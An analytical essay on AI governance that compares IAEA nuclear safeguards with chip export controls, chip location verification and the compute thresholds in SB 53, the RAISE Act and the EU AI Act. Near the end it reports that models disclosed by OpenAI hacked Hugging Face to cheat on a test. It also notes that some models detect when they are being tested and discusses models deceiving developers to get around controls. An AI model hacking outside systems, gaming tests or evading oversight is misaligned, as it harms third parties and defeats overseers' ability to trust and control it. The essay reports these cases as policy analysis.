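An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but can't tell whether a person or a program chose a drone's target. Researchers who want enforceable limits on AI have therefore studied the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors have counted nuclear material for decades. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

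Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that was mainly about AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She sorted this work into four problem areas: how societies first deal with a transformative technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within individual countries.

Her main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and consider options that might otherwise seem too radical to discuss. The critics she cites object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI is general-purpose, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its risks.

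These objections are weakest when history is used only as a source of options. In the 1940s the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy. Someone who proposes an international monopoly on AI chips can cite Bohr to show that serious people have made equally ambitious proposals. But the precedent doesn't show that a monopoly would work, and Bohr persuaded neither leader.

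Applying nuclear concepts to AI seems to require more similarity between the two technologies than Hatz suggests. One of her examples is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from mutual assured destruction. Under it, states don't race to build a superintelligence, because rivals could sabotage their data centres. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas this version requires a state to notice a rival's project and stop it in time. Whether a state could do that depends on facts about data centres and software that deterrence theory doesn't cover.

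A warning from a nuclear failure applies to AI only if the cause of that failure is also present in AI. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers discover that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a lesson, but the nuclear case only prompts researchers to ask the question, and they answer it mostly from facts about AI.

Her selection rules may also have favoured the analogy. She included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, and some of the strongest criticism appeared in magazines such as *Foreign Affairs*. The 43 works are therefore good evidence of how researchers use the analogy but weaker evidence that it helps.

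### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and have a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. Under the plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

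Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues instead emphasise that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals won't regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

This warning applies whether or not chips resemble uranium, which supports Hatz's main finding, but it is too strong as a general rule. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them, yet nearly every state joined. Boudreaux and colleagues reply that by then the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. A better version might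 be that an agreement can favour a few states as long as it doesn't leave one of the main rivals behind. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it would probably see a freeze on chip numbers much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

Even this version is uncertain. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and might have rejected any plan. If so, the failure is weak evidence of which terms a rival would accept.

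### How nuclear safeguards work

The NPT requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. These are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the process in detail.

- Declaration: the state reports every facility that holds nuclear material, except uranium mines, mills and some waste sites, and describes its layout.
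- Accounting: operators record how much material enters, leaves and stays in each area, and the state passes these figures to the IAEA.
- Inspection: inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anybody has touched stored material.
- Follow-up: if the figures don't add up, the IAEA asks for an explanation or repeats its measurements, and can report the state to the UN Security Council.

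The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of what a state needs for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Some critics think half or even an eighth of these amounts would be enough. Inspectors usually visit monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

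Inspectors don't have to check everything. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with a kilogram of plutonium in each, and a thief empties eight of them. Inspectors who check 250 cans at random have about a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one. If the thief instead takes an eighth of the contents of 64 cans, checking 35 gives about the same chance, but the inspectors need instruments that can detect the smaller loss. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection.

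No state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though North Korea did so after leaving. Baker also found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the treaty's safeguards. However, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that inspectors missed, because the original agreements were designed to check only declared ones.

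After the 1991 Gulf War, governments learned that Iraq had nearly built a nuclear bomb, partly in buildings next to ones inspectors had visited. The IAEA then wrote the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country. Inspectors still rely on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. The stronger system has also had little testing. Baker counts only one state, Iran, as having pursued nuclear weapons while under it, and Iran denies that it did.

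### The same steps for chips

The argument for treating chips like nuclear material comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models because large amounts of it are easy to detect, its quantity can be measured, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and very few companies make them. They also compared training with uranium enrichment, because both are long, expensive processes that turn an input few people can make into something powerful.

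The comparison is inexact, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips do the processing, so they are more like centrifuges than uranium, and the IAEA mainly accounts for the uranium. An inspector who only counted chips would not know what models a data centre had trained, just as one who only counted centrifuges would not know how much weapon-grade uranium a plant had produced.

The table shows how each step might carry over to AI chips. The last column draws on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the technical options.

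| Step | Nuclear material | AI chips | Readiness of the chip version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States report facilities | States or companies report data centres | Cloud companies already keep most of the records |
| Accounting | Running totals by weight | A registry that follows each chip from factory to disposal | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Inspection | Counting, weighing, sampling | Counting chips, measuring power use | Possible now |
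| Checking use | Enrichment level, missing material | Counting operations, proving what a training run did | Needs years of research |
| Significant quantity | Enough for one bomb | No agreed amount | None |

Sampling should be easier with chips, because a state needs a lot of them to train a large model. If 1,000 chips are missing from a data centre that should have 100,000, an inspector who checks 230 at random has a 90 per cent chance of noticing.

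The significant quantity is much harder to apply to AI chips. The closest equivalent so far is in an American export rule from November 2026. The rule applies to foreign data centres that give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Officials calculate this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which comes to 16,000 units. About 750 H100s therefore reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number, citing TechCrunch.

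No physical threshold makes 750 chips dangerous and 700 safe, because a small number of chips can perform the same computation as a large number if they run for longer. At 10^15 operations per second each, roughly an H100's speed on the 16-bit numbers common in training, 750 chips would need a little over four years to perform the 10^26 operations that 10,000 chips finish in 116 days. A kilogram of plutonium, by contrast, will not explode by itself however long its owner waits.

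### Scarcity, demand and wear

Detectors at ports can pick up radiation from uranium and plutonium, but chips give off no such signal, so customs officers have to rely on paperwork or open the box. Chips are easier to find when thousands run together, because a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared cameras can see from a distance. But power use alone doesn't show whether a data centre is training AI or running, say, a climate simulation, and Ansari knows of no published study that measures how often relying on it would cause false alarms.

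The main advantage of chips over nuclear material as a target for controls is that their supply is more concentrated. According to Sastry and colleagues, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments that coordinates nuclear export controls, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. For example, only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced designs.

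But scarcity can end sooner than people expect. Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. The Soviet Union built one in four years. Analysts cited by Ansari disagree about how advanced China's chip industry is. Some call it generations behind, while others describe domestic chips that approach recent Western designs.

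Nuclear material changes when people use it. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium and waste, so inspectors can compare what went in with what came out. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in a chip, so inspectors who find every chip in its place still don't know what the chips were used to compute.

Few civilians need highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, so restricting them costs most of the economy very little. But chips have a huge commercial market, and their sellers can afford to lobby. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, reported that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in three months from selling less advanced chips in the region, even with its best ones restricted. Widespread civilian use is also one reason Vaynman and Volpe predicted that AI would fall in their dead zone.

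Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stock that inspectors counted in 1970 matters just as much today. AI chips become outdated within several years. This helps whoever controls the supply, because a buyer who can't get new chips falls behind. But a safety feature built into new chips spreads only as fast as owners replace their old ones.

### Why chip controls miss existing weights

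Knowing how a nuclear weapon works is often not enough to build one, because the material is so hard to make. By contrast, releasing a model's weights lets someone with moderate expertise skip the training that chip controls were meant to restrict. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to such a release.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold a model with 200 gigabytes of weights, even if the developer used 10,000 chips to train it. Controls designed to detect large purchases will not usually detect a purchase of three chips.

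Chip controls still limit how many copies of a model someone can run at once. That limit matters a great deal to a government that wants a million AI agents working on its weapons programme, but hardly at all to a person who needs only one copy to carry out an attack. The controls also slow down anyone trying to train the next model.

The United States briefly had a direct export control on the weights of some advanced models under the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, but officials never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights and tightened the controls on chips. Protecting weights now seems to depend mostly on the developers' own security.

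### Baker's case for verification

Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on large-scale training, and compares three likely obstacles with ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. The first is secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and inspectors under the New START treaty counted warheads through soft covers that hid their design. The second is cost. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, and Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. The third is a lack of legal precedent, but the IAEA started small, with research reactors, and took on more as states got used to it.

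Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, each obstacle would be no worse than one that states have managed before. Researchers would have to develop secure ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments would have to set up an early, incomplete system that they could extend quickly.

Each comparison is reasonable, but an AI treaty would face all three obstacles at once. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being manageable, there would be only about a 50 per cent chance that all three were. Much of the difficulty is also in the preparations. The IAEA got its stronger powers only after Iraq had shown that the old ones were inadequate, and an equivalent near miss with AI might do more harm.

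### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them or enforcing rules. Some already exist, such as cloud companies' billing records, export controls and physical inspection. Chip registries and software that checks a chip's location need only engineering work. Others need research, including counters that record how many operations a chip performs, methods for proving which training run produced a model, and switches that disable a chip if it lacks a valid licence. The most speculative is a system that would start a large training run only after several parties approve it, much like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, and nobody has built a prototype of it.

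Ansari's main conclusion is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. But Ansari rates registries, inspections and monitoring of chip factories, which most resemble the IAEA's work, as suitable for a treaty and fairly close to ready. There is still no reliable way to show what the chips have been doing. Ansari thinks hardware for this purpose should meet the IAEA's standard for seals, which is that interference should leave evidence even if it can't be prevented.

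The necessary chips could arrive too late. Ansari cites estimates that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. If work started at the end of 2026, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and in Ansari's scenarios that period ends in about 2032 or 2036. These are one author's judgements from published work, so secret projects could be further along.

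Some proposals assume more than this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop training runs above a limit, using a chip registry, licences and caps built into the chips. It cites the NPT as a model and argues that credible mechanisms already exist. By Ansari's ratings, this is true of export controls and nearly true of registries, but not of built-in caps, and the paper concedes that some of the hardware isn't ready.

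### What breaks when the IAEA model moves to AI

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the IAEA's accountability as strong because inspectors measure physical things, such as the number of centrifuges or traces of uranium, and don't need to be as capable as the people they inspect. Tests of an AI model have no such physical basis. They can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and some recent models can detect when they are being tested.

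This is a serious objection to an agency that inspects models. It is less serious for one that counts chips, since that is also a physical check. But a chip count is harder to interpret than a quantity of plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for roughly one bomb, whatever its owner says, while ten thousand chips could be running a weapons project or a video service. To find out which, the agency would need the kind of evidence that Rost thinks inspectors can't get.

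The IAEA also has little power to enforce its findings, and an AI agency might have even less. Any state can leave the NPT with 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, years after the violations. If an AI treaty had the same notice period, a state that began training on the day it left could finish a training run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips about seven months after giving notice. With 100,000 chips it would take a little over three months, most of it the notice period. A treaty that allows more chips therefore leaves other states with less warning.

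### US export controls up to December 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and relaxed them in January 2026. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the default had been to refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200, but officials would now consider each application case by case. Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough chips, and an independent US laboratory had to test the product. By December, according to Eastland, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences.

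Chinese companies could use chips without owning them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres rented computing power to Chinese customers. This seemed legal for years, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

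Nuclear safeguards don't face quite this problem. A state can pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium, but the enriched uranium has to be shipped home, whereas a customer who trains an AI model on chips abroad can download it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing limits by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad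 can also come under the rule if their owner starts serving such a customer. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for some American companies.

Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS had in mind: faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and changes in the military balance. The rule keeps the technical definition of a controlled chip but now also covers the activity of giving certain customers access to computing power, wherever the chips are. That makes it somewhat more technology-neutral, although it still measures the activity in units of chip performance. It also exempts recommendation systems,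 such as those used by online shops, so officials have to know what customers use the chips for.

### Checking where chips are

The proposed Chip Security Act would address smuggling by requiring a way to check whether exported chips have gone to a prohibited country. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose among methods including audits, company statements and location signals.

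The signals locate a chip by timing its reply. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

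The industry has given different accounts of whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, claims Nvidia staff told him the company could track its chips. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the claim. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found location signals to be the cheapest option as well.

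The bill would help officials locate chips but not switch them off. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also criticises it for mentioning only "periodic" audits, when nuclear inspectors make some visits at random and at short notice.

Eastland reported that, on 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence package. The package would also include two other bills. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) says these would give Congress more oversight of chip exports and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Congress still has to pass the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

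### What the controls have achieved

The controls have clearly changed where chips go, but they have not stopped smuggling. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months of 2025. If each cost $40,000, that is 25,000 chips, more than 30 times the amount in the November rule. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Nvidia calls the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

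Nvidia's argument would be absurd for plutonium, since losing a single significant quantity could give someone enough for a bomb. It is more reasonable for chips, because the export controls are meant to keep a rival behind, and smuggled chips matter only in proportion to how many the rival has. Smuggling on this scale therefore weakens the controls without making them pointless.

It is much harder to say whether the export controls have slowed Chinese AI. Studies cited by Ansari describe the controls as mostly successful at limiting the spread of the best chips, but also describe Chinese models that perform competitively within months of leading American releases. A gap of several months could mean that the controls kept Chinese developers from catching up, or that they did very little. Sales and smuggling figures can't settle the question, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies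 would have built with unlimited chips. Another study in Ansari's survey, using a game-theoretic model, found that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the growth of the rival's own chip industry.

### What one precedent can prove

Controlling a scarce input is the part of nuclear governance that applies best to AI. It works for nuclear weapons because few facilities can produce the fissile material and civilians have little use for it. Training the largest models also requires advanced chips that few factories can make. But copying a model doesn't require them, chips have many other buyers, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. Governments can therefore probably use chip controls to delay new models and limit how many copies people run, but they are much less likely to be able to deny someone an ability for decades.

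Even with nuclear material, nobody knows how much safeguards contributed to the small number of nuclear states and the absence of nuclear terrorism. Sastry and colleagues give the rules some credit, but alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged governments, and there is no history without the NPT for comparison. A single success is also weak evidence about how often such systems work. It can't rule out a success rate as low as one in twenty with much confidence, because the first attempt would still have a one in twenty chance of succeeding at that rate.

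A single historical case is most useful for disproving a claim that something is impossible. In the 1950s many governments would have considered surprise inspections an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty, but most of them later accepted some. This is good evidence against the claim that states would never let foreign inspectors into their data centres. It doesn't show whether the inspectors would learn anything useful there, which depends on chips and software.

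## How rules based on training compute have performed

Chip controls affect who can train a large AI model. Compute thresholds leave developers free to train one, but give them extra legal duties if training uses more than a set number of operations. These thresholds are so new that nearly all the evidence is about which models they cover, and it is much harder to tell whether they have prevented any harm.

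### Why legislators chose compute

A law about dangerous models needs some way to pick them out, and training compute has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts. For an ordinary language model, training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token (a word or a piece of one). A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about:

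6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

An outsider who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can roughly check a model's training compute. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold exempts students and small firms. For years, models trained with more compute were also usually more capable.

The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, when probably no model had reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators used almost the same wording that year in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), officials who review the threshold must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they will be covered, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

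### Thresholds in three laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The Illinois law was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027. The table compares the EU's threshold with those of California and New York.

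| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Test for dangerous behaviour, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The Commission can change it without a new law |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | The legislature must amend the law |
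| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | The legislature must amend the law |

California imposes additional duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

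Under the EU's rule, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for example because a large number of businesses use it. Officials can therefore correct a mistake about one model without changing the threshold. California's threshold is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the law however capable it is.

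An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Most Californian bills passed in 2027 will take effect in January 2028, so a new threshold could easily take a year to come into force.

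### Claude models below the Californian threshold

In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to pass that threshold soon.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that these included some models that had advanced the frontier. The next day, in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

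Anthropic is probably still a "frontier developer" under SB 53, because a company qualifies by training a single model above the compute threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Fable, Anthropic's most capable public line of models, was above it. But nearly all of the law's safety duties apply to individual models, so a developer needn't publish a report when it releases a model below the threshold, and the law only encourages it to report incidents involving one. Even the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only risk from frontier models.

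Anthropic publishes safety reports on its new models whether or not SB 53 requires them, so a reader may notice no difference. But the law wouldn't stop it from publishing less about most of its 2026 models. The law can also cover an inefficient older model but not a better new one.

California's method of counting operations prevents some of these gaps. A developer that fine-tunes an earlier model must also count the operations used to train that model, so updates to a very large model stay covered. A more efficient model trained from scratch isn't covered if its training falls below the threshold. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and probably still covers most of these Claude models, although Kaplan wrote that many used considerably less than 10^26 operations.

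The disclosure also casts doubt on how well outsiders can verify compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Nesov, for instance, had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations and now thinks several were below 10^26. He had to infer compute from clues such as prices. An inspector with access to the company's records would get a much more accurate figure, but SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections.

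California's law is partly meant to produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Ziosi (2026) explains that the state faced what amounts to the Collingridge dilemma about when to regulate, and responded by requiring companies to disclose more. If the compute threshold misses models that reached the frontier with relatively little compute, the state will learn least about the models that would best show where its assumptions are wrong.

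### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If an ability takes 10^26 operations today, then after t years it will take:

10^26 ÷ 6^t

The requirement falls to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and drops below 10^25, the EU's threshold, once 6^t exceeds 10, which takes about 15 months. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, but still predicts that the threshold will miss powerful new models and flag old, inefficient ones.

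| Efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | Time to fall below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 5.9 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold a year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |

The rate matters a great deal for California. Suppose training a model to have a certain ability took 10^26 operations in September 2025, when the governor signed SB 53, and legislators' new threshold took effect in January 2028. By then, the same ability would take about 3 × 10^25 operations at the slowest rate in the table, but less than 2 × 10^24 at the fastest.

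These calculations assume that the rate stays constant and that the compute needed for the dangerous ability falls as quickly as it does for the average ability. They also assume that whoever wants the ability knows the latest methods, but companies often keep these secret, so a small developer might be years behind.

Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), one technique improves efficiency fourfold at 10^25 operations but only 1.1-fold at 10^20. Gains measured on the largest models are therefore a reasonable guide to gains near the legal thresholds, but they probably exaggerate how soon a university laboratory could train a model with a given ability.

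More basically, nobody has a good unit for measuring capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units of constant size, the way each extra degree on a thermometer means the same amount of extra heat. An efficiency estimate depends on which scores a researcher treats as equal, so the "sixfold" figure is less exact than it appears.

Progress in training efficiency could also speed up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published on how badly 13 of its models predicted text from its codebase after the first stage of training. This error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may account for part of the change, so efficiency isn't necessarily improving seven times faster.

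### Raising the number or lowering it

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower thresholds, but some of the loudest critics of thresholds say they are too low. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In late November he said the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations used to train leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

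Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, they used less than ten times 10^25. Sacks may still be right about the largest models at some companies. He is also right that a fixed threshold covers more firms as chips get cheaper. The 10,000 chips that would take 116 days to perform 10^26 operations could perform 10^25 in about 12 days.

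Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on what the law is for. If legislators want to catch any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because training an equally dangerous model takes less compute over time. If they want to supervise whichever companies are ahead, it should probably follow those companies' spending.

SB 53 has both aims. It defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm from a single incident, either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. But it directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier might pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that California might then need another law. At the faster rates in the table, models behind the frontier could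 pose such a risk within a year or two of a dangerous ability first appearing.

### What training compute leaves out

People can also get better results from a model by using more compute when they run it. Suppose a model succeeds at breaking into a certain computer on 2 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who runs it 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, although the model's weights and training compute are unchanged. Repeated attempts help most on tasks like hacking, where it is obvious whether an attempt has succeeded.

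A panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The plan would also let California cap that amount, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Neither measure is law yet. The cap would apply to an activity, AI research done by AI, and measure it in a technical quantity. Officials would have to decide which computations count as research, which is harder than adding up the compute used in a training run.

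Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates another gap. If the stronger model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the new one takes 2 × 10^25, SB 53 appears to count only the smaller figure. The AI Act also counts the compute a developer uses to generate training data, but running a model takes far less compute than training it. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered models distilled from frontier models at a cost of more than $5 million.

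ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. They benefit from distillation, but also from copying methods that others have already shown to work, which saves them from running failed experiments.

A model below the compute threshold isn't necessarily safer than one above it. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that SB 53 wouldn't cover the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or trick than comparable American ones.

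Counting operations may not make sense on some future hardware. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain, with artificial neurons that send each other brief pulses and do little in between. Some compute with continuous electrical signals, so they perform no separate additions or multiplications to count. Regulators could estimate how many ordinary operations it would take to simulate the chip, but the estimate would depend on how detailed the simulation had to be. The leading models run on conventional chips, so this problem is hypothetical for now.

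### The Hugging Face hack

The best-known failure of California's SB 53 so far was probably unrelated to compute. In one of the escapes that OpenAI disclosed, in July 2026, the models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

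The law's list of reportable incidents suggests why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires mass casualties or enormous damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". None of these conditions mentions a technology, and a lower compute threshold wouldn't have changed them.

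In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under much older and more general laws, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. The general laws allowed the state to sue over conduct that the specialised law had missed, but only after the hack, and a court has yet to decide whether they apply.

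The governor's panel recommended expanding incident reports and shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. These changes would help with the next such incident even if the 10^26 compute threshold were changed or dropped.

### Testing what models can do

A law could base duties on a model's abilities instead of its training compute. For instance, it could apply to any model that can find serious flaws in well-protected software. This rule would not go out of date when training became cheaper.

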